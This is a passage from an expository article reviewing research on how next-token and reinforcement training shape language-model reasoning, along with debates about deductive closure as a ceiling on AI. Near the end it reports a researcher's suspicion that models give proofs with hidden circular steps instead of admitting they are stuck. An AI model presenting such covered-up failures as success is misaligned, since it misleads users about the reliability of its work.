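| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with no examples in the prompt | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with a few examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the path backwards | 20, the most tested |

The models that wrote out the path needed only 20 training updates to learn the 20-step task. Models trained on paths of six to eight steps never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter paths could handle up to eight steps, which suggests that finding the method is harder than using it. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers learned at least 15 hidden steps from a mixture of short and long paths. The five-step ceiling therefore applies to training on a single depth with only the final answer scored, and isn't a general limit on what a transformer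 can compute.

The problem also changes when the graph is in the model's weights instead of its prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on every link in one fixed graph and on the full paths to some of its end points. They then tested the models on paths to the other end points, which the models had seen only as separate links. Next-token training succeeded even on very large graphs. The models had apparently stored points on the same path as similar lists of numbers, so they could choose the first step by its similarity to the goal. This considerably limits the original failure result, which Nagarajan also co-authored. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and it's unclear how often facts in ordinary language are stored this way.

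These results suggest that next-token training is bad at teaching models to look many steps ahead through information in the prompt without writing the steps down, at least when only the answer reveals the plan. This is probably one reason a chain of thought helps. Like the reversed path, it lets the model write out the plan before making the decision that depends on it.

### Choosing the punchline first

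Some tasks have no single correct answer but still require planning ahead. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to choose it before deciding on shoes and spies.

"Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap" tests next-token training on four small tasks. In sibling discovery, the model trains on triples from a hidden family tree, each listing two children and then their parent, and has to produce new valid triples. In triangle discovery, it has to produce three points that are all linked to one another. In the other two tasks, it writes a scrambled list of links that must join up into a single circle or a single line. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If a model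 writes 100 triples, of which 40 are copied from the training data, 20 are invalid and 10 repeat other new ones, its score is 0.30.

In sibling discovery, next-token training has the same weakness as in the path problem. The model predicts the parent after both children, when the parent is easy to identify, so training doesn't push it to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn directly which second children can follow each first child. With 10 parents and 100 children each, that means learning 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, whereas a model that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 1,000 links between parents and children.

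The researchers trained Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, with the answer hidden from its input for part of the training objective. It scored nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks as it did with next-token training. Hiding the answer helped small transformers much less than it helped Gemma, but a small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size. In almost all cases, the next-token models did badly mainly because they repeated their training data.

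In a second experiment, the researchers put a meaningless random string before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. The model produced varied and valid outputs even when it always picked its most likely token. This worked about as well as randomly sampling each token, the usual method, and sometimes better. The string may let the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping many ideas open at every token, but Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't understand the effect.

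The path problem shows next-token training failing altogether, but these tasks show only that it needs more data for this kind of planning. The researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. When they compared training methods on news summaries, the gain in variety was slight and didn't appear in every test. They didn't test chains of thought or reinforcement training, which aim to improve a single answer, and it isn't clear that those methods would make a hundred answers more varied.

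### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton argues that language models learn from the wrong kind of data. In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A system that acts in the world can compare its predictions with the results of its actions. Next-token training data show what someone wrote in a given situation, but not whether it was a good thing to write. Sutton concluded that a model trained this way has no goal and no truth to check itself against. He also denied that it could provide useful prior knowledge, since prior knowledge has to be about something that can turn out true or false.

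Patel replied that models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and so must have had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

Patel gave a fuller answer in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. For a single token, the mathematics supports him. Suppose the model draws a token at random and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the real text and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all possible draws, the reinforcement update is

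Σₐ p(*a*) *r*(*a*) ∇ln p(*a*) = p(true token) × ∇ln p(true token)

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights. The next-token update is ∇ln p(true token), which points in the same direction. If the true token has a probability of 0.01, the next-token update is 100 times as large, because it uses the right answer directly instead of waiting for the model to hit on it by chance.

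The comparison is less convincing for longer stretches of text. In next-token training, the next input is always the real text, so a bad guess doesn't affect later inputs. This also allows the cheat in the five-path problem. If the model were rewarded for reaching the goal, a wrong first step would make the whole attempt fail. But a reward for the complete path gives the model little more information about the hidden steps than the loss on the first choice already does. Reinforcement training would probably help mostly by letting the model write out its steps and making the useful ones more likely.

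Sutton's claim that there's no right answer to check against is true of next-token training, but it no longer describes how companies train their leading models. Reinforcement training rewards correct answers and working code, and an agent that runs a command gets the actual result. Sutton's point about the physical world is still serious, because automatic checks are much easier to build for mathematics and programming than for medicine or business. Patel concedes that people design the environments in which models learn from rewards, and that the rewards carry very little information, since a pass or fail mark on a 30,000-token attempt carries at most one bit. Sutton also objects that models don't learn from surprises while people are using them.

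The best-supported part of Patel's reply is that imitation gives reinforcement training a starting point, as it did for R1-Zero. Patel is less convincing when he says that whether imitation produces a model of the world or a model of people is a semantic question. As in the dam example, a link learned from written reports can lead a model to predict the wrong result for an action. Outcome training can correct such an error only if the model tries that action or a similar one.

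### Rewards from the start

Patel accepts that imitation may not be needed forever, since AlphaZero did better than AlphaGo without human games. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that imitation may even do harm, because next-token training teaches a model to exploit superficial patterns, a habit that later reinforcement training can't easily undo. They compared two programs on a 9 × 9 Go board. One imitated 100 top players before learning from rewards, and the other learned from rewards alone. They report that imitation held back the first program's later learning.

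The evidence about language models comes from tests in two deliberately strange programming languages, Brainf\*\*k and Befunge. The prompts explained all the rules and gave worked examples, and the tasks would have been easy in Python. With ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly in Brainf\*\*k 13% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 did so 65% of the time. On copying a five-character string, GPT-4o scored 0% and o1 scored 95%, but o1 scored only 1% on sorting five items. In Befunge, GPT-4o printed words correctly every time with ten examples, and o1 did so 93% of the time. Neither could write a program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

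These tests show that models from 2024 were poor at applying a familiar skill in an unfamiliar notation. They don't show that next-token training caused this, because the experiment didn't include a language model trained without it. In Brainf\*\*k, o1 did far better than the rest, and it had next-token training followed by reinforcement training, the order that Han and colleagues want to replace.

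The Go result is also hard to transfer to language. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so a program that starts from nothing can learn from every game. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, and a model that writes at random will practically never find a correct one. Han and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then gradually adding tokens and difficulty until the model can move on to ordinary language. That plan relies on skills carrying over from one notation to another, and the language models in their own tests did this badly.

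## Does reinforcement training add abilities that the base model lacked?

Han and colleagues want to do without next-token training, but companies still usually train a base model on text first and then apply reinforcement training. Reinforcement training can raise scores a great deal, as it did for R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME. Researchers disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems that the base model couldn't, or only makes it more likely to write correct solutions that the base model could already produce. Most experiments try to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base and trained models many attempts at the same problems.

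### What many attempts can show

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reinforcement training raises the success rate to 10%, the trained model is ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its chance of success within 256 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. Scores based on many attempts therefore hide gains in reliability and show mainly which problems a model can solve at all.

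Because benchmark scores average over many problems, a trained model can score higher than its base model at *k* = 1 and lower at large *k*. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them half the time and the other four only once in 10,000 attempts. Training then raises the score from 5% to 30% with one attempt per problem, but lowers it from nearly 100% to about 61% with 256 attempts.

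Pass@k also counts lucky answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks at random has a 23% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 256 tries. A base model doesn't guess at random, but most studies check only the final answer, so some of its successes at large *k* may come from faulty reasoning.

### Support and reachable outputs

Suppose that a solution depends on twenty choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all twenty right in about one attempt in a million, and 256 attempts have only about a 1 in 4,100 chance of including a success. If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.95, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, even though the base model could already make each of those choices.

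The two models have the same support, meaning that they give a probability above zero to the same outputs. Nearly any two models do, because softmax gives every token some probability. Even a model with random weights gives the correct solution a probability above zero, so next-token training also "only reweights" in this sense. It is more useful to compare the models' reachable outputs, the ones each is likely to produce within a stated budget. The base model in the example would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of solving this one problem, which is 3.6 billion tokens at 5,000 tokens per attempt.

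In practice, the support can be smaller, because sampling programs often ignore unlikely tokens. Two of the studies discussed below set top-p to 0.95, a common choice, so the program draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a solution needs a token outside that group, no number of attempts will produce it. Training can then make the solution possible by slightly raising that token's probability.

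### Evidence that training reweights

Both sides of the debate respond to a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to the summary by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, its main result is that standard reinforcement training often raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large *k* about the same, and sometimes lowers it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps the model find solutions more efficiently that the base model could already write.

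Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on 29 school word problems from GSM8K. When always choosing its most likely token, a model with 1.5 billion weights got these problems wrong before reinforcement training and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. However, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time with a single attempt, so the result is only weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

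Du and colleagues also looked for changes inside a similar model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most during training represented arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. When the researchers added these features to the base model's activations, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. But this measure counted only answers inside the required markers. Without that requirement, accuracy changed much less, so most of the early gain came from formatting. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the marker requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

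The most detailed comparison is *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It tests Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement training raised the model's pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then ran the base and trained models on the same text, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain.

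| How the answer was written | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model with "Wait" forced in at fixed kinds of places | 4.48% |
| Base model with "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice where the two models disagree | 14.74% |
| Base model with the trained model's top choice where they disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

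A single opening word recovers about a third of the gain, presumably because it steers the base model towards a kind of text it has already learned to produce. Zhang and colleagues cite work that takes such openings from the training data. If that data included chains of thought from other reasoning models, some of the ability the base model already had would come from their reinforcement training. This is a real possibility, since DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, but the experiment doesn't test it.

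The 4% figure can understate the change. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each, and each choice affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. In the answers that the researchers examined, about three-quarters of these changes were ordinary differences in wording, and words like "Wait" made up only 2% to 3%. The rows for "Wait" and for the base model's own top choice suggest that the improvement depends on choosing the right token at the right place.

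Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple version of the reweighting account, in which training only makes the base model's most likely answers more common. They imitated this without training by sampling answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, this raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points for three models, but the trained models were still about 10 points ahead. On the AIME problems it gave no consistent gain. The reward must therefore add information about which of the base model's less likely choices are good, even if the base model already gave every choice some probability.

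At *k* = 256, the base model and the trained model scored almost the same, 61.6% and 61.4%, matching the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The combination of the two reached 67.5%, clearly ahead of the trained model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. The trained model's choices therefore seem to be useful for more problems than the trained model solves, probably because training also reduced the variety of its answers. Its 16 answers to a problem had on average 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

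### Evidence that training adds skills

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), where prolonged reinforcement training increased the number of problems their model could solve at large *k*. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that such gains generally appear where the base model solved few problems.

Almost any mathematics problem may resemble one that a base model saw in training, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a task that it can't have seen. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbours, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another, func_15, puts a pair of marks around each letter. Applying func_16 first, as in func_15(func_16("aab")), gives «a»«b», but applying func_15 first,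 as in func_16(func_15("aab")), gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's.

The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to a model with 8 billion weights. The model saw each function's code while writing practice solutions but not while training on them, so it had to remember what each name meant. The researchers then trained copies of the model further in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

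| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement training on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Next-token training on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement training on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Only reinforcement training on pairs of functions taught the model to combine them, and the skill extended to longer combinations than those in training. Before this training, the model usually ignored that one function was inside another. Afterwards it never did so on three-function problems, and its most common failure was a mistake in applying one of the functions. The skill also carried over to the number game Countdown, where accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had practised combining only strings. It failed completely if the researchers hadn't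 first taught it Countdown's basic arithmetic steps.

Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 points at pass@1024. They see this as clear evidence of a new skill, because the gap should shrink if training only reweights existing skills. But reweighting can also widen the gap before shrinking it. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 1,000. At *k* = 1 they differ by less than a tenth of a point. At *k* = 1,024 they score 10% and 64%, and at *k* = 100,000 both score nearly 100%. So a widening gap shows that the base model's chance of success is small compared with 1/*k*, not that it was zero.

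The result still matters because a solution that takes tens of thousands of attempts to appear is useless in practice, and training reduced that number to a few. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems, and their model acquired one if "unsolvable" means unsolved in 1,024 attempts. The correct output follows logically from the functions' definitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can get beyond what follows from its training data.

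### Problems that give no signal

In the standard method, the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, they all fail in 98% of cases. The model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach, and Cai and colleagues use this to explain the findings of Yue and colleagues.

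Their remedy is a three-step cycle, repeated three times. They first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They then pick 20 problems near the model's limit, 10 it rarely solved and 10 it never solved, and train it on a stronger "teacher" model's solutions to them. Finally, they apply reinforcement training to problems of suitable difficulty.

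They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using AIME and MATH-500 problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement training lowered it by 0.5 points. Cases in which a model failed a problem in all 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. Of the original 538 failures, 226 became successes, so there must also have been 38 cases in which a model failed a problem it could solve before.

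This is weaker evidence for reinforcement training than it looks. The teacher's solutions may account for some of the gain, since they show the model the steps it was missing. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME and 12.2% of the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base on the 2022 to 2025 exams. A tight length limit or an unsuitable prompt could cause such a difference, and then some of the improvement would come from learning to handle that limit or prompt.

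### Thin coverage and the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), tried to explain why these studies disagree. In earlier work nobody knew what the base model had learned from its training text, so they controlled all of their models' training. They generated word problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which, and trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement training on problems at one of four difficulty levels. They counted an answer as correct only if the steps were also correct, which mostly removes lucky guesses.

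On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which problems the models practiced on, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, training at the "edge of competence" (11 to 14 operations, where the base model sometimes succeeded) always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. So reinforcement training expanded what the models could solve when next-token training had covered a type of problem thinly and the practice problems were difficult but still possible.

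The training text had to cover the basic steps, though. In another experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and varied the share of simple examples from the new setting in the base model's training text. Reinforcement training carried the skill over to the new setting, even for the longest problems, when that share was 1%, but not when it was zero or 0.1%. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding about Countdown. In a third experiment, doing some next-token training on harder problems before reinforcement training gave better results than spending the same amount of computation on reinforcement training alone. The teacher's solutions may have helped in a similar way in Cai and colleagues' study.

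Cheng and colleagues found a similar split in much larger models, with 12 and 14 billion weights, after reinforcement training on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. But coverage isn't the only factor, since adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of competition programming problems.

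They propose that training changes how often the model uses each strategy. Suppose a base model tries every case 90% of the time, uses a formula 9.9% of the time and works backwards 0.1% of the time, and that the training problems reward only formulas and working backwards. Under their idealised assumptions, training removes the unrewarded strategy and keeps the ratio between the others, so the model uses a formula 99% of the time and works backwards 1% of the time. On a new problem that only working backwards can solve, pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%. On a problem that only trying every case can solve, it falls from nearly 100% to zero. Training can therefore increase or reduce the range of problems a model can solve in a given number of attempts without adding a strategy.

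To see whether real models behave this way, Cheng and colleagues used another language model to identify the strategy in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to tell, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of them.

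### Longer problems

The twenty-choice example is hard to train on directly, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward. With only five such choices, it succeeds 3% of the time, and about 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If training on these shorter problems raises the probability of making each choice correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, the model solves the twenty-choice problem about 1% of the time, which is often enough to start learning from it. A training schedule that moves from easier to harder problems is called a curriculum.

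In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built a curriculum by linking GSM8K questions so that the answer to one is used in the next. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, so she earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. A mistake in the first question makes the other two answers wrong as well.

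The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, checking only the final answer. Compared with a model that spent the same computation on single questions, it did much better on chains:

| Questions in the chain | Before training | Expected if errors were independent | Trained on single questions only | Trained on the curriculum |
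|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 56.7% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Before training, the model did far worse on chains than expected from its accuracy on single questions. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to a separate skill, keeping track of earlier results and using them correctly. Training on single questions barely improved this skill. Training only on chains of five didn't help much either, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from them. The curriculum model also improved on some unrelated tasks. Its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic problems, but fell slightly on geometry.

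The trained model also kept its lead at pass@128 on chains of six, seven and eight questions, longer than any in its training. Motwani and colleagues take this as proof of reasoning paths that the model couldn't reach before. That conclusion is fair for 128 attempts, but with one attempt the model still solved only 2% to 4% of these chains.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the cost of training grows with the length of a proof. Their program, ScaleLogic, generates a list of facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and four candidate conclusions. Each conclusion has a proof of the same depth, but in three of them the program has removed or changed one fact or rule. The model has to find the conclusion that still follows. A guess is right 25% of the time, so pass@k is useless here, and the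 researchers instead counted the training steps *T* that a model with 4 billion weights needed to reach 90% accuracy with one attempt. For proofs of depth *D*, they found

*T* ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 when the rules contained only "if" and "then", and rose to 2.60 when they also contained "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth roughly doubled the resources needed in the simplest logic and multiplied them by six in the richest. A power law fit the results very closely, and better than an exponential curve in every case. Failures like those Bachmann and Nagarajan found with next-token training had raised the possibility that the transformer design prevents long reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that their results suggest the training is responsible instead, and that better methods and data could let models reason further.

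By default, each model trained on proofs of every depth up to the target, which makes some of the problems easy. In the second-simplest logic, this gave a power-law exponent of 1.70. Moving gradually from shallow to deep proofs lowered it to 1.33, while training only on the deepest proofs raised it to 2.36. Models trained on depths up to 12 or 14 could solve somewhat deeper proofs, but their accuracy fell to the level of guessing at about three times the training depth. The power law comes from a fairly narrow range of depths and may not hold for proofs of hundreds of steps.

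### What training suppresses

A model that has learned one reliable method gets more reward from using it than from looking for others. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, examined this effect in a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it first on a stronger model's solutions to logic puzzles and then with reinforcement training on the same kinds of puzzles. Neither stage included mathematics. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult olympiad problems, and used an automatic classifier to label each passage of its answers as, for example, computing, checking, backtracking or proposing a hypothesis.

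Training on the stronger model's puzzle solutions taught the model to propose hypotheses and backtrack, which it had hardly done before. Pass@32 on the olympiad problems rose from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement training raised it further, to 29%, and roughly doubled the length of unbroken runs of calculating and checking. But it also reduced the number of hypotheses per answer from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of backtracks from 0.41 to 0.08.

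The researchers then added a bonus for correct attempts that the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement training. Hypotheses and backtracking returned nearly to their earlier levels, and pass@32 rose to 36%. The extra seven points amount to about seven problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Reinforcement training without the bonus also improved the score, even though it suppressed exploration. The bonus seems to help mainly when the first approach fails and the model needs another.

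In other experiments, by contrast, reinforcement training made reconsidering more common. R1-Zero began to write "wait" much more often, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. The difference may be due to the starting point. Those two models rarely reconsidered at first and gained from doing it more, while Maniparambil and colleagues' model had just learned to do it from a stronger model and then practiced on puzzles that it soon solved directly. If that is right, reinforcement training moves a model toward the amount of exploration that earns reward on its training problems. A model trained on problems it can solve with a familiar method would then be poorly prepared for problems that need a new one.

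### Small models and frontier models

The models in these experiments had between 100 million and 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. It's hard to predict how the results would change at that scale, because the December 2025 explanation gives reasons to expect either smaller or larger gains. A larger base model is trained on more text, so fewer problems are thinly covered and there is less room for gains at large *k*. But companies can also afford much longer reinforcement training on much harder problems, and those are the conditions under which the small models gained.

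The published scores of leading models don't settle whether reinforcement training adds abilities that the base model lacked. R1-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME, for example, is in single-attempt accuracy, which could rise with or without new abilities. A fair test would compare the trained model with its base model over hundreds or thousands of long attempts at each problem, and outsiders can do this only when a company releases both models. Later mathematical results from leading models show what the systems can do after training, but without the same attempts by their base models, we can't tell which stage of training the ability came from.

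## Can a model get beyond what follows from its training data?

Even if that fair test showed exactly which abilities came from reinforcement training, it would not settle whether the text a model learned from sets a limit that no later training or search can pass. People often express this worry by saying that a language model can only recombine what others have already written. Logicians have a precise version of that limit, which is much less restrictive than it sounds.

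### Deductive closure

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows logically from them, however long the derivation. For example, three statements about a dam might be: the gates are open, if the gates are open then the river floods, and if the river floods then the road closes. Their closure includes "the river floods" and "the road closes". It also includes endless trivial statements, such as "the road closes or the moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its halves is.

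Around 1930, the logician Alfred Tarski set out conditions that any such notion should meet. If Cn(*X*) stands for everything that follows from the statements in *X*, the conditions are:

- *X* ⊆ Cn(*X*): the closure contains the premises.
- If *X* ⊆ *Y*, then Cn(*X*) ⊆ Cn(*Y*): adding premises never removes a conclusion.
- Cn(Cn(*X*)) = Cn(*X*): closing twice adds nothing.

A model can't get beyond what follows from its training data by learning from its own valid conclusions, because anything that follows from those conclusions already followed from the data. However long it proved theorems and trained only on those proofs, it might get much faster at finding proofs, but every theorem would still follow from the original text. The set of conclusions that follow from its data, called the closure, grows only when new premises come from outside, for example when a user pastes in a laboratory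 report.

### Two proposed ceilings

The idea entered the debate about AI in 2025 through *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue between Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, two researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Demski gave AI about a 60% chance of reaching general intelligence by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave the work then under way at AI companies less than a 4% chance.

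Benson-Tilsen pointed out that language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their progress might stop near the human level. Demski accepted this for next-token training alone but argued that later kinds of training raise the limit. When a model learns from human ratings, the limit is how well people recognise a good answer, and people can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have written. Automatic checks raise the limit again, because nobody has to judge each answer. Beyond these, Demski described a limit called the deductive closure of human knowledge, which he credited to TJ, an attendee at a live debate. A system at this limit would know everything people have written down and could reach any conclusion that follows from it. Demski expected such a system to beat every human expert on questions that don't need creativity.

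He then proposed a higher limit, the inductive closure. It adds the generalisations one can infer from cases, then everything that follows from them, then further generalisations, and so on.

Demski thought the models of the time were far from either ceiling. They explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with no mistakes he could find, but they made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. Their proofs of new theorems typically contained a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. He suspected that companies had trained the models to satisfy a request rather than admit that they were stuck. These were one person's impressions of models from 2025 or earlier, and he hadn't yet discussed category theory with models that write long chains of thought.

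Benson-Tilsen replied that models lack the ability to originate ideas. He says a person has an idea "originarily" if they come up with it themselves, even if someone else had it first. He thinks that children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and attach the word "chair" to it later, while language models copy the concept from text. He also argued that text contains very little about how people discover things. With a few exceptions, such as the mathematicians George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, researchers publish the finished result and leave out the false starts and the half-formed combinations they dropped, so a model trained on those publications gets no examples of these steps.

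Demski agreed that writing shows little of a mind's inner workings but doubted that this would be a lasting barrier. He thought the models were already a little creative and expected larger models and better training to make them more so.

### What the closure contains

The deductive closure, which both sides of the dialogue treated as a meaningful ceiling, is extremely large in mathematics. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from a short list of axioms about sets, and a large collection of web text is bound to include that list. The closure therefore contains every theorem the axioms can prove, including the answers to any famous open problems they settle. A commenter on the dialogue objected that even a superintelligent system might never derive all of this, and the reply was that the closure needs a limit on computation.

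Without such a limit, a simple program can work through the closure by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof. But with 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of exactly 100 symbols, and formal proofs of interesting theorems are usually far longer. Staying inside the closure also doesn't separate models from people, since a mathematician who proves a theorem from the standard axioms stays inside it too. The objection that a model only recombines what was already there applies equally to every proof people have written.

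For the web as a whole, the definition breaks down in another way, because web pages contradict each other. Some say that the Nile is the longest river, and others say that it isn't. From the first claim, it follows that the Nile is the longest river or the moon is made of cheese. The second claim rules out the Nile, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same two steps prove any statement, so in classical logic a single contradiction is enough to put every statement in the web's closure, and no output could lie outside it.

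One repair is to take every largest selection of pages that is free of contradictions and keep only what follows from all of them. This keeps "Paris is in France" and drops claims about which river is longest. But it treats a flat-earth page the same as a physics textbook, so it would also drop the claim that the earth is round. A sensible version has to weigh sources by reliability, and logic alone doesn't supply the weights. Language models come closer to this in one respect, because they can give each river some probability of being the longest instead of deriving every claim from the contradiction.

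### How a conclusion can be news

A conclusion that follows from the training data can also be very hard to derive. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody knows the answer.

In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. In the dam example, the gates, the river and the road each have two possible states, giving eight combinations. "If the gates are open, the river floods" rules out two of them, and "if the river floods, the road closes" rules out another two. The conclusion "if the gates are open, the road closes" rules out two combinations that the premises have already eliminated. By this measure, a valid deduction never adds information to its premises, and the whole of mathematics carries no information.

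The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. He answered that some deductions are informative because they bring in individuals that the premises don't consider together. In Johnson-Laird's puzzle about who loves whom, for example, the premises name only Anne and Beth, and the reasoner has to bring in Charles and Diana. On Hintikka's account, however, simple reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" remains uninformative.

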